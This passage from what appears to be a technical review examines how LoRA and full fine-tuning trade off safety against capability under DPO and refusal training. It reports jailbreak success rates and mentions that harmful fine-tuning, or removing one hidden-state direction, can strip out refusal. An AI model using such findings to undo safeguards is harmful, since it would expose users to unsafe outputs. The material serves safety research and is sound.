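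For Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter's advantage mostly disappears. After the second stage, the model fully fine-tuned with DPO was safer than the LoRA model on all three jailbreak tests. On WildJailbreak, its attack success rate was 22.9 percent, compared with 29.4 percent for the LoRA model. The two scored almost the same on MMLU and HumanEval. The fully fine-tuned model scored 0.2 points higher on MT-Bench and 2 points lower in mathematics, a difference of only 10 problems out of 500. At least for these two models, LoRA seems to have preserved capability under DPO mainly by learning less.

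Each result comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable. Alderete and colleagues cite simulations in which comparing one run per method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones. Adding the data in stages could also have changed the results in ways that stopping early would not.

Refusal training gives more support to the idea of a better frontier. The Llama adapters reduced attack success to 1.5 percent or less, far past the safety level at which full fine-tuning with DPO had collapsed, and lost only about a point on MMLU. The difference in training objective could explain this, but adapters also did better when the objective was the same. In all four of Mou and colleagues' models, they were safer and had better dialogue scores than full fine-tuning on refusals with general data mixed in. Learning less cannot explain both improvements.

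Even here, the studies do not compare adapters with the strongest alternative, which is full fine-tuning limited to preserve capability. Mou and colleagues fully fine-tuned their models to refuse, using three passes over the safety data, and report results only for the final models. A single pass or a lower learning rate might have achieved most of the safety gain without the collapse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did test their reasoning models after every pass, but their learning rate was 50 times the one Mou and colleagues chose for full fine-tuning, so their fully fine-tuned models may have lost much of their reasoning ability before the first test.

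## Why might a low-rank update leave other abilities intact?

Adapters may have preserved other abilities under DPO because they learned less, but this does not fully account for the results of refusal training. Two research groups offer a geometric explanation. A low-rank update changes a weight matrix in only a few directions, so it should leave other abilities intact if they depend on different directions. Other researchers doubt that safety has directions of its own, and a 2026 thesis argues that the low-rank limit can also distort the balance between training goals.

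### Directions in a weight matrix

A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers, the input, into another, the output. Singular value decomposition (SVD), the method Shuttleworth and colleagues used to find intruder dimensions, rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part has an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a singular value $\sigma_i$. W takes the amount of the input that lies along each $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of $u_i$ to the output. The input directions are orthogonal (at right angles) to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, the part with the largest $\sigma_i$ comes first.

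A LoRA update BA has rank at most r. If the matrix takes 4,096 inputs and r is 8, the adapter's output is zero for at least 4,088 independent input directions. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes much more widely. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one and roughly counts the strong directions. After full fine-tuning on refusals, the change to a 14B reasoning model had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers.

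Low rank alone doesn't guarantee that other abilities stay intact, because a real input has some component along every direction. The adapter's few directions could be exactly the ones the model uses for mathematics.

### The orthogonality argument

Mou and colleagues argue that the directions are different. Call the original weights $W_0$ and the change from safety training $\Delta W$. Split an input x into a part $x_0$, which lies along the input directions of $W_0$, and a part $x_\Delta$, which lies along those of $\Delta W$. The new output is then:

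$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,x = W_0x_0 + \Delta W x_\Delta + \underbrace{W_0 x_\Delta + \Delta W x_0}_{\text{interference}}$$

If the two sets of directions are orthogonal, the interference terms are zero, so the original weights process their part of the input as before and the safety update processes the rest.

To test this, the researchers took the eight strongest input directions of each update and of the original matrix and computed the similarity of every pair. They used the largest value as the overlap for that matrix and reported the five matrices with the most overlap in each model. The overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

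This could explain how the adapters preserved capability despite their larger weight changes. DPO changed the weights much less than refusal training did, which fits its weaker effect on both safety and capability.

The researchers also measured how far training moved the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They ran 400 benign and jailbreak instructions through the models before and after training and compared the hidden states at the last token. Refusal training with LoRA moved them less than full fine-tuning did on benign instructions, but more on jailbreaks. An adapter that had simply learned less would have moved them less on both. This is the best evidence in the paper that the adapter's effect was selective, although it concerns refusal training rather than DPO.

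### Testing the derivation

The derivation has a gap. A full-rank matrix has as many input directions as there are inputs, so together they fill the whole space and leave no orthogonal directions for the update to use. Take a matrix with just two inputs:

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The strongest input direction of $W_0$ is (1, 0), and the update is orthogonal to it, so an input of (1, 0) still gives (3, 0) after training. But the output for an input of (0, 1) grows from (0, 0.5) to (0, 2.5). If the model used that weaker direction to recognize, say, a question about chemistry, the update has made the signal five times as strong.

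The measurements cover 8 directions out of several thousand, so the argument applies only to abilities that depend on those 8. The strongest directions in the weights also may not be the most important ones for a given ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead uses gradients from small datasets for reasoning, coding and truthfulness to define the directions to protect. A gradient shows which weight changes would affect performance on a task most quickly, so this definition is closer to what a developer wants to preserve.

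An overlap below 0.1 is also close to what chance would produce. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest similarity between eight random directions and eight others is about 0.04. Across about 200 matrices, the highest value would be around 0.06.

The adapter's input directions are likely to be near-random because they must be combinations of the rows of A, which starts out random. Standard software sets A's initial entries between about −0.016 and 0.016 for a matrix of this width. At Mou and colleagues' learning rate of 0.00001, three passes over the safety data would move an entry by roughly 0.002 at most. The low overlap may therefore come largely from LoRA's random initialization and be weak evidence about safety. Full fine-tuning has no random starting matrix and builds each update from the inputs to the weight matrix, so the update responds to directions the model already uses.

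This would also explain why the adapters needed larger weight changes. An input has only a small component along a random direction, so the adapter needs large weights to have much effect.

Chance cannot be the full explanation, however. Mou and colleagues also trained adapters on 4,000 finance questions and 4,000 code examples. These adapters overlapped more with the original directions than the safety adapter did, and they reduced general performance more. Random starting values would affect all three in the same way, so the training data must have contributed to the differences.

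Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran a more direct test. They first compared updates from rank-4 adapters and full fine-tuning in a 14B reasoning model, looking at both input and output directions. The LoRA updates overlapped less with the original weights in most parts of the model, but the difference was sometimes small. They then tried to reduce the overlap further, which should help if overlap is what damages reasoning.

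Penalizing overlap during training made little difference. Another method removed the original matrix's 64 strongest directions from the finished adapter, on both the input and output sides. Because this weakened safety, the method also scaled up what remained by as much as 25 percent. The resulting models had a slightly better balance of safety and reasoning on AIME, GPQA and one programming test, but a slightly worse one on another. Overlap with the strongest directions may matter a little, but these results do not suggest that it explains most of the loss from full fine-tuning.

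### The overshoot theorem

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory that does not depend on measured overlap. They replace the language model with a single matrix, trained to minimize squared error on a base task, which represents an ability such as reasoning, and a new task, which represents safety. Training starts from $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, which solves the base task perfectly, and continues on the new task alone, whose perfect solution is $\Theta_{\text{new}}$. The constant C is the average squared size of the correct answers, so a model that always output zero would have a loss of C.

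The theory makes three main assumptions:

- The input directions that carry information for one task are orthogonal to those for the other.
- Inputs also contain noise in every other direction. It is much fainter than the other task's signal, but not zero.
- The largest singular value of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$ is not too large compared with the smallest nonzero one of $\Theta_{\text{new}}$. Only the third result below needs this.

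The first result is that full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly but ends with a base-task loss of at least C, no better than outputting zeros. This happens because any weight outside the new task's directions turns noise into error, so the best solution for the new task sets those weights to zero, including all the ones the base task needs.

The second result limits what LoRA can learn. It uses the stable rank of a task's solution, which the paper calls its intrinsic dimension, or intdim:

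$$\text{new-task loss} \;\ge\; C\left(1-\frac{r}{\text{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{new}})}\right)$$

If safety had an intrinsic dimension of 40, a rank-1 adapter would still have at least 97.5 percent of the possible loss. But in the paper's experiments, rank-1 adapters made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. If the linear model is reasonably accurate, most of the 40 to 100 directions that full fine-tuning changed were unnecessary.

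The third result gives the cost of choosing too high a rank. Let Δ be the overshoot, the number of ranks beyond what the new task needs. Then, apart from a term that becomes negligible as the noise gets fainter:

$$\text{base-task loss} \;\le\; C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\text{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{base}})}$$

The adapter first learns the new task with as many ranks as that requires. Each surplus rank then erases one of the strongest remaining directions of the base task, because doing so removes a little noise.

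Suppose safety needs rank 1 and the developer chooses rank 16, so 15 ranks are surplus. Xue and Mirzasoleiman simulated base tasks with intrinsic dimensions of 118.5, 15.5 and 1.2. For the first, the loss from the surplus is at most 15/118.5 of C, or about 0.13C. For the second, it could be 15/15.5 of C, or about 0.97C, which is nearly a total loss. In the third simulation, no rank worked well for both the safety task and the base task.

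These are upper limits. The paper's lower limit divides by the full rank of the base task instead. If the task used all 4,096 directions of a matrix, the lower limit for 15 surplus ranks would be about 0.004C. The true value at an intrinsic dimension of 118.5 could then be anywhere from 0.004C to 0.13C.

### How well does the theorem fit DPO?

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that tasks are orthogonal, which rules out direct conflict between safety and other abilities. Real requests are less cleanly separated. For example, "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill my neighbor?" share most of their words, and the model needs many of the same features to understand both.

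The theorem also compares models trained until they stop changing, which matters a great deal for full fine-tuning. With a signal strength of 1, a noise strength of 0.01 and a step size of 0.25, the paper's formula for gradient descent implies that each step halves the remaining error on the new task but shrinks the base-task weights by only 0.005 percent. After 10 steps, the new task's error is about a thousandth of its starting size, while the base-task weights have shrunk by 0.05 percent and would take nearly 14,000 steps to halve.

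So even in this model, full fine-tuning can do well on both tasks if it stops early. The theorem explains why LoRA might be safer to train for a very long time, but it does not show that LoRA has a better trade-off in a short run, such as Mou and colleagues' 64 steps of DPO.

DPO differs from the linear model in other ways too. Squared error has a fixed target that training can reach. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, so there is no final solution of a known rank. DPO also compares the model with a frozen reference, which has no counterpart in the theory. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested their ideas only with refusal training.

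They suggest that reasoning has a high intrinsic dimension and instruction following a lower one, which would explain why LoRA failed on their small instruction-tuned model, but they measured neither dimension. Mou and colleagues also found a slight effect of rank that does not match the theorem, which predicts that surplus ranks should harm the base task. In their experiments, very high ranks weakened the safety gains, and very low ranks reduced capability more.

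### Is there a separate safety subspace?

The orthogonality argument holds only if safety occupies a subspace (the set of all combinations of some chosen directions) that other abilities do not use much. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters and did not find one. They used full fine-tuning throughout, rather than low-rank adapters.

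Their first candidate came from alignment itself. They subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the strongest directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of the new update that lay in the candidate subspace. As a control, they kept the part in a random subspace of the same size. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, with mathematics accuracy for the model trained on mathematics and harmfulness for the one trained on harmful answers:

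| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.74 |
| Strongest half of the alignment directions | 26% | 2.61 |
| Random half of the alignment directions | 25% | 2.09 |
| Half of the directions from a random matrix | 25% | 2.15 |
| All | 30% | 3.41 |

The strongest alignment directions increased the effect of both kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions in which any update has a large effect, not safety directions.

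The strongest half of the directions preserved 52 percent of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21 to 25 percent for the controls. It preserved 60 percent of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50 percent for the controls. The increase in harmfulness was more concentrated in those directions than the gain in mathematics, and the other aligned models showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. This is consistent with a subspace that matters for both safety and mathematics, but more for safety.

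In a second experiment, they mixed 20 percent harmful data into the mathematics data and removed the alignment directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. They also compared the strongest directions of different updates and found that harmful training overlapped more with mathematics training than with alignment. This is evidence against a separate safety subspace, which alignment and harmful training should share, since one builds safety and the other destroys it.

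Repeating these tests on a 1B Llama model after DPO with 10,000 preference pairs gave the same pattern. This is the most relevant check for DPO, but it used only one very small model and no adapters.

### Evidence that a few directions control refusal

Other experiments show that a very simple change can make a model refuse. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing one direction from a chat model's hidden states could disable refusal, while adding it could make the model refuse harmless requests. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) used this to strengthen safety without any training. They ran 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through a model and calculated a safety direction by subtracting the average hidden state for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones. They then made a rank-1 change to every matrix that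 writes to the hidden state, pushing its output slightly in that direction.

On Qwen2.5-7B, this edit reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 90.7 to 36.7 percent, as scored by the paper's judge. The MMLU score rose by 0.1 points, and the model still answered 99 percent of ordinary instructions. On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the share of ordinary instructions answered fell from 98.6 to 91.4 percent. A rank-one edit can therefore improve safety with little loss of knowledge, but it may make a small model refuse too often.

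*LSSF* (2026) reports a similar result for weights changed by training. Adding only the leading low-rank components of a safety update made models safer with little effect on general ability. The full update also contained changes that reduced general ability. The paper concludes that the leading safety components are independent of the directions for general capability, while Ponkshe and colleagues hold the opposite view.

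The dispute matters for tools that repair adapters. Fine-tuning an aligned model on a small amount of harmful data can undo its safety training, and several tools try to reverse this by limiting the adapter to a supposed safety subspace. If safety and learning are inseparable, such tools should remove usefulness along with harm. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov et al., 2026) tested this after SFT on 19,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The method derives alignment directions from the difference between aligned and pretrained weights. It preserves the part of the adapter that lies along these directions on both the input and output sides, and shrinks the rest instead of deleting it. SafeLoRA, an older tool, projects selected parts of the adapter onto a similar subspace.

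| Model | Attack success, Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval, Llama 3.2 3B | Attack success, Gemma 3 4B | IFEval, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 2.69% | 73.57% | 2.50% | 76.50% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.58% | 82.96% | 48.85% | 84.42% |
| LoRA, then SafeLoRA | 62.12% | 80.89% | 4.04% | 85.06% |
| LoRA, then CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20% | 1.35% | 85.78% |

CSULoRA removed the harm on both models and kept all of the gain in instruction following on Gemma and 60 percent of it on Llama. SafeLoRA worked on Gemma but failed completely on Llama, so how a method uses the subspace matters as much as the subspace itself. The safety score comes from software that searches for common refusal phrases, so it doesn't measure whether a reply is harmful. It is also hard to know how much the chosen directions contributed without a comparison with an adapter that was simply scaled down.

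Most of these findings are compatible. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a few directions can control refusal in a particular model. They reject the stronger claim that these directions affect only safety and remain the same when the model trains on something else. Even if the stronger claim is false, an adapter can add refusals through a small change that doesn't disturb mathematics much. But later mathematics training could damage the safety that the adapter added if it uses some of the same directions.

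Safety could also have its own directions that are hard to find in the raw weights. Wang and colleagues argue mathematically that a safety subspace is easier to recover with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses hidden states as many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) treats safety and general learning as entangled in ordinary weights and rewrites the weights in a form meant to separate the two.

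### Could the low-rank limit favor one goal over another?

The same limit that might protect other abilities could also weaken some of what a developer wants to teach. *GA-LoRA*, a 2026 thesis, examines this problem for DPO with several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each goal has its own gradient, and full fine-tuning can follow the sum of these gradients, while an adapter can follow only the part of the sum that lies within its few available directions.

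An adapter can improve one goal much more than another, even when the developer values them equally. Suppose a model has two weights, where raising the first improves helpfulness, raising the second improves harmlessness, and both gradients have length 1. With the goals valued equally, full fine-tuning moves the weights by (1, 1). If an adapter can move only along the direction (0.96, 0.28), it keeps 0.96 of the helpfulness gradient but only 0.28 of the harmlessness gradient. The adapter therefore moves 1.24 units along that direction, which changes the weights by about (1.19, 0.35). Helpfulness improves 3.4 times as much as harmlessness.

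The thesis uses "directional distortion" for the turn away from (1, 1) and "trade-off distortion" for the unequal weakening of the two gradients. Low rank does not inherently favor helpfulness, and harmlessness would have gained more with an adapter direction of (0.28, 0.96).

One of the thesis's corrections, GA-LoRA-Geo, estimates how much of each goal's gradient the adapter retains and scales up that goal to compensate. In the example, it would multiply helpfulness by 1/0.96 (1.04) and harmlessness by 1/0.28 (3.57). The adapter would then move 2 units, changing the weights by (1.92, 0.56). The ratio is still 3.4 to 1, because an adapter with only one direction can change the weights only along that direction. Rescaling the goals helps only if the adapter has several directions. The thesis therefore adds a second correction, which periodically applies SVD to the accumulated updates and uses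 the result to give the adapter better directions.

The distortion is probably small early in training. Because B starts at zero, the first update under plain gradient descent is the full gradient restricted to the random input directions in A. With rank 16 and 4,096 inputs, this update keeps on average 1/256 of the gradient's squared length, whatever the goal. By chance, one goal may keep more of its gradient than another in a particular matrix, especially at rank 1, but these differences should mostly average out over a few hundred matrices. A serious imbalance is more likely to develop later, as A adjusts to whichever goal has the largest gradients, or when one goal depends on only a few matrices.

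The experiments used DPO to train Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion on preference pairs for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. GA-LoRA-Geo generally ranked more held-out pairs correctly than ordinary LoRA and often drifted less from the reference model. The gains were greatest on harmlessness pairs and in the larger models.

The better results on harmlessness pairs fit the idea that ordinary adapters weaken harmlessness training more than the rest, which might contribute to the weak safety results of DPO with LoRA. But giving harmlessness more emphasis in training would also be expected to improve results on those pairs, even if geometry played no part. Results on separate tests of the models' behavior were uneven. Ranking two given responses correctly is easier than writing a safe and useful one, so a correction that improves ranking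 may do little for the responses a model writes.

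## How do rank, layers, learning rate and adapter type change the balance?

If a low-rank limit protects a model's other abilities, a tighter limit should protect them better. Tests of different ranks only partly support this, and in some of them the best learning rate changed along with the rank. Developers also choose which matrices to adapt, how large to make β, and whether to use LoRA or another kind of adapter. More of the evidence on these choices comes from refusal training or ordinary fine-tuning than from DPO.

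### How much rank does safety need?

Refusal training seems to need only a very low adapter rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained adapters of different ranks on the MLP layers of their 14B reasoning model and drew a frontier through the ten checkpoints from each run. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and AIME performance, and the best or close to the best between safety and GPQA performance.

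Mou and colleagues varied the rank of refusal-trained adapters on instruction-tuned models and found that rank had only a slight effect. However, their 14B model did best at rank 16, and they conclude that larger models need higher ranks. They do not report the 14B model's scores at other ranks.

Both 14B models have the same Qwen2.5 architecture, so size cannot explain why one did best at rank 1 and the other at rank 16. The training data is a more likely reason. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained on the uniform refusals in DirectRefusal and tested on plain harmful questions, while Mou and colleagues trained and tested on jailbreaks. Recognizing a disguised harmful request may require a higher rank than refusing an openly harmful one.

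The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. Mou and colleagues list ranks from 4 to 20 in a related analysis and do not mention rank 1. Since rank had little effect on their other models, a rank-1 adapter might have done almost as well as rank 16 on the 14B model.

That analysis also shows that adapters use all their available rank. At every rank from 4 to 20, the finished update to Llama 3.1 8B had as many non-negligible singular values as the rank allowed. If safety needs only one or two directions, the others still change the model, as the overshoot theorem assumes.

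With DPO, rank has mattered little in the range developers normally use, as Plaut's agent experiments showed. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a variant of DPO and compares it with ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B. Ordinary DPO scored 63.5 percent on GSM8K at rank 4, 64.4 at rank 16 and 63.8 at rank 64. The largest gap is about 11 problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. The variant's lead over ordinary DPO grew at higher ranks, so the training objective can affect how much a model benefits from extra rank.

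### Why a rank test can mislead

The α/r factor links rank to step size. With the usual optimizers, each entry of B moves by roughly the learning rate on the first step, regardless of rank. Doubling the rank doubles the number of terms that add up to the layer's output, so without dividing by r, the output would change about twice as much.

If a developer keeps α at 16 while raising the rank, α/r shrinks and offsets the extra terms. If the developer raises α in proportion to the rank, for example by always setting it to 2r, α/r stays constant and each step has a larger effect at higher ranks.

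*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* works out how the best learning rate should change in each case. With constant scaling, the largest term in the effect of a step is proportional to the rank times the square of the learning rate. The square arises because changes to A and changes to B multiply each other. A fourfold increase in rank therefore calls for half the learning rate:

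| Scaling of BA | How α changes with rank | Best learning rate after a fourfold increase in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | In proportion to r | Half as high |
| 1/√r | In proportion to √r | About 30% lower |
| 1/r | Fixed | About the same |

Experiments with constant and 1/r scaling broadly matched these predictions. They covered SFT on several language and image models and reinforcement learning on mathematics, but not DPO or safety training.

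A rank test in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) shows how this can cause confusion. The paper trains an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, using the same Bradley–Terry preference model as DPO. The test set α to 3r and kept every other setting fixed:

| Rank | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% | 67.1% | 63.8% |

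The paper attributes the drop to high ranks having too many free parameters for 750 training examples, which causes them to overwrite what the model already knew. The drop may instead come from too high a learning rate. Because α/r was 3 throughout, the best learning rate at rank 64 should be about half the best rate at rank 16. The fixed rate seems to have been chosen for rank 16, which has the same score as the paper's selected configuration, so rank 64 was probably trained at about twice its best rate. In the learning-rate experiments with constant scaling, doubling the best rate could substantially worsen the loss or make training diverge. A run at rank 64 with a lower rate would show which explanation is right.

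The two refusal-training studies avoided most of this problem. Both kept α at 16 and the learning rate fixed, so the multiplier fell from 16 at rank 1 to 1 at rank 16. In theory, the best learning rate should hardly depend on rank with this scaling, but the theory describes large ranks and may not hold at rank 1. In the experiments, small ranks such as 4 usually worked best with slightly lower learning rates than large ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also used ten checkpoints, which helps because an adapter that learns too fast may still have a good early checkpoint.

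### Different adapters need different learning rates

A fixed learning rate can also distort comparisons between versions of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate. Its own experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, code, common sense and instructions. One of the variants, PiSSA, starts A and B from the strongest directions of the original matrix instead of from random numbers and zeros. These are mathematics scores for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model at rank 128:

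| Learning rate | Standard LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000011 | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA looks 60 percent better than LoRA at the lowest of these learning rates, but LoRA is clearly better at the highest. This table includes each method's best score from the full sweep, and those two scores differ by only 0.2 points.

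The paper attributes the difference to the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. On a small Qwen model, the curvature at the start of training was about ten times higher with PiSSA than with standard LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower. The best rate also depends on batch size. For standard LoRA on the Gemma model, it rose from 0.0002 with 16 examples per step to 0.0011 with 128, which is another reason to treat the tenfold rule as approximate.

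In the paper, accuracy on mathematics and code tended to rise with rank for all the methods when the learning rate was tuned separately at each rank, which suggests that high ranks need not hurt learning. But these tests measured only the new task, so they do not show whether a well-tuned high-rank adapter forgets more.

### How β and rank limit different things

A developer worried about damage from DPO can lower the adapter's rank or raise β to constrain how training changes the model. A lower rank restricts the updates to the model's weights, while a higher β penalizes changes in its outputs more strongly.

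A larger β makes the DPO loss level off after a smaller change in the responses' probabilities, but it does not directly limit changes to the weights or to the model's answers to prompts outside the training data.

Rank limits how many directions each matrix can change in, but not how far it can move in them. A rank-1 adapter with large enough entries could make a model refuse almost everything. A full-rank update could alter every matrix but barely change the probabilities of the responses in the preference data. β therefore still needs to be chosen carefully when the rank is low.

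β also takes time to have an effect. For a pair whose log-probability gap has changed by g nats since training began, the gradient is proportional to:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$$

At the start, g is zero and σ(0) is 0.5 for any β, so the gradient is proportional to β. As g grows, the second factor shrinks, and it shrinks sooner when β is large. A large β therefore strengthens the early gradients and weakens the later ones, which may explain why Feng and Yang say it can cause overly aggressive updates, although people usually describe it as cautious.

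Adam-type optimizers rescale gradients, which largely cancels β's direct scaling of the DPO gradient. β also controls how quickly the gradient's sigmoid factor shrinks as the margin between chosen and rejected responses grows, but this effect is small at first. After the margin grows by 1 nat, the factor is 0.475 with β = 0.1 and 0.488 with β = 0.05. After 10 nats, it is 0.27 and 0.38. Halving β may therefore make little difference in a short run, whereas the learning rate matters from the first step.

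The available sweeps suggest that β matters, though not dramatically. Feng and Yang found 0.2 slightly better than the other values they tried, using full fine-tuning on their question-matching task. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used DPO with LoRA to train an 8B model to judge legal answers, on 2,540 preference pairs. The paper varied three settings one at a time, starting from β = 0.1, rank 32 and a learning rate of 0.00002:

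| Setting | Accuracy at each value |
|---|---|
| β | 70.1% at 0.01, 71.8% at 0.05, 73.7% at 0.1, 72.9% at 0.2 |
| Rank | 71.0% at 8, 72.2% at 16, 73.7% at 32 |
| Learning rate | 70.5% at 0.000005, 73.7% at 0.00002, 72.1% at 0.00005, 69.4% at 0.0001 |

Accuracy varied by 4.3 points across learning rates, 3.6 across values of β and 2.7 across ranks. The ranks covered only a fourfold range, while the learning rates and β values each covered a twentyfold range. Rank 64 brought no further improvement. Each figure comes from one random seed, and a later version of the model varied by about 0.6 points between seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

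The paper attributes the poor result at β = 0.01 to forgetting, because the model did worse on judgments of conciseness. This fits β's role of keeping the model close to the reference model, but the sweep didn't test general capability separately. The sweep also can't show whether the best β depends on rank, because it never varied the two together.

Plaut varied both β and rank in the agent experiments, combining β values of 0.05 and 0.1 with ranks of 16 and 64 on four models. Different training data and orders, two judges and three random seeds brought the total to 480 combinations. The models showed the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness at both values of β, and neither setting clearly improved the frontier.

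This is useful evidence about common settings, but a twofold change in β is small, and rank 64 is already close to full fine-tuning in many tasks. The experiments also did not measure mathematics, knowledge or coding. Testing whether β can replace a tight rank limit would require ranks as low as 1, a much wider range of β, and a learning rate retuned for each combination.

### Which matrices and layers should the adapter change?

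In Qwen and Llama models, the MLP part of each layer has three matrices:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big[\,s(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\,\big]$$

The up-projection and gate projection each expand the input into a longer list of numbers. The function s turns the gate's numbers into weights, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The down-projection then shrinks the result back to the input's length.

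Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested where to put rank-1 adapters during refusal training of their 14B model. Adapting only the MLP gave a frontier similar to adapting both the MLP and attention. Adapting only the up-projection was often as good as adapting all three MLP matrices, and it gave a better trade-off on the two programming tests. Adapting only the down-projection did noticeably worse. They do not know why the up-projection works best.

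They then adapted only the up-projections in 16 of the model's 48 layers. Adapting layers 17 to 32 worked about as well as adapting all 48 on AIME and GPQA, and only slightly worse on programming. Adapting layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 gave a noticeably worse trade-off. The best of these small adapters has about 300,000 trained parameters, or 0.002 percent of the model.

The ranges overlap, so this test does not show exactly which layers matter for safety. The middle range shares half its layers with the late range and a quarter with the early one, so only layers 21 to 24 are unique to it. Those layers may be especially important, or the adapter may need layers from both sides of them.

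Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for refusal in a different way. They copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but without that safety training, then counted refusals. Their largest test used a 7B reasoning model with 28 layers, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, and used a similar filter for the harmless ones:

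| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP matrices | 61 | 33 |
| MLP matrices in the 9th to 12th layers | 13 | 1 |
| Everything in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Everything in the second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

The MLP accounted for far more of the refusal behavior than attention did. This supports Xue and Mirzasoleiman's choice of MLP adapters, but some of the difference may come from copying more weights, since the MLP matrices in this model contain about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices.

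The over-refusal results suggest a risk in training only the MLP. The matrices that brought back most of the useful refusals also brought back most of the unwanted ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's MLP adapters were not tested for over-refusal and could have the same problem.

Zong and colleagues divided the MLP layers into blocks of four and added the most useful block at each step. They repeated this search on three smaller sets of harmful prompts for each of two model pairs, and layers 9 to 12 were chosen first all six times. But this block's lead was small in the larger test, where adding it alone produced 13 refusals and adding a block near the end of the model produced 11. Copying the second half of the model also worked better than copying the first half, even though the first half contains layers 9 to 12.

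The two studies agree less about depth than their summaries suggest. The 9th to 12th layers lie between 29 and 43 percent of the way through the 28-layer model. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's 48-layer model, the same depth is roughly layers 15 to 20, all in the early range that did poorly. The first four layers of their successful middle range are also in this region, so the results do not flatly contradict each other, but they do show that copying layer numbers from one model to another is unsafe.

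The blocks also interacted. As Zong and colleagues added blocks in the larger test, the number of harmful prompts refused rose from 13 to 64 with six blocks, then fell to 61 with all seven, so adapting more layers may not always make a model safer. The test copied finished weights, though, and an adapter trained in those layers can adjust to the frozen layers around it.

None of these layer tests used DPO with LoRA. DPO also trains on rejected responses and can change how a model writes its answers, so it may need adapters in different layers than refusal training does. Until someone tests this, adapting all the large matrices is a reasonable default for DPO. Adapting only the up-projections in the middle layers is an option to try for refusal training.

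### LoRA, IA3 and learned prompts

LoRA accounted for 96 percent of the nearly 50,000 adapter configuration files that Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) collected from Hugging Face for *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They compared it with three less common methods on instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

IA3 learns scaling factors for the keys and values in attention and for the activations inside the MLP. A factor of 1.1, for example, strengthens a signal by 10 percent. Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a short series of vectors to place before the user's input. These vectors act like extra words but need not correspond to real ones. P-tuning is a more elaborate version that also learns continuous vectors as part of the prompt.

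The main training data contained ordinary conversations and was not designed to teach safety. The researchers studied both SFT and DPO, using the public datasets UltraChat for SFT-style conversations and UltraFeedback for preference data. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had scored four answers to each prompt for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The top answer became the chosen response, and a random one of the other three became the rejected response.

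Taraghi and colleagues examined whether ordinary training damages the safety a model already has. In November 2025, they reported that across 235 trained models and 11 kinds of harm, LoRA and IA3 tended to improve safety scores, while prompt tuning and P-tuning generally lowered them. In a revised version, they more cautiously describe LoRA and IA3 as generally safer than the prompt-based methods and warn that even harmless training data can weaken safety.

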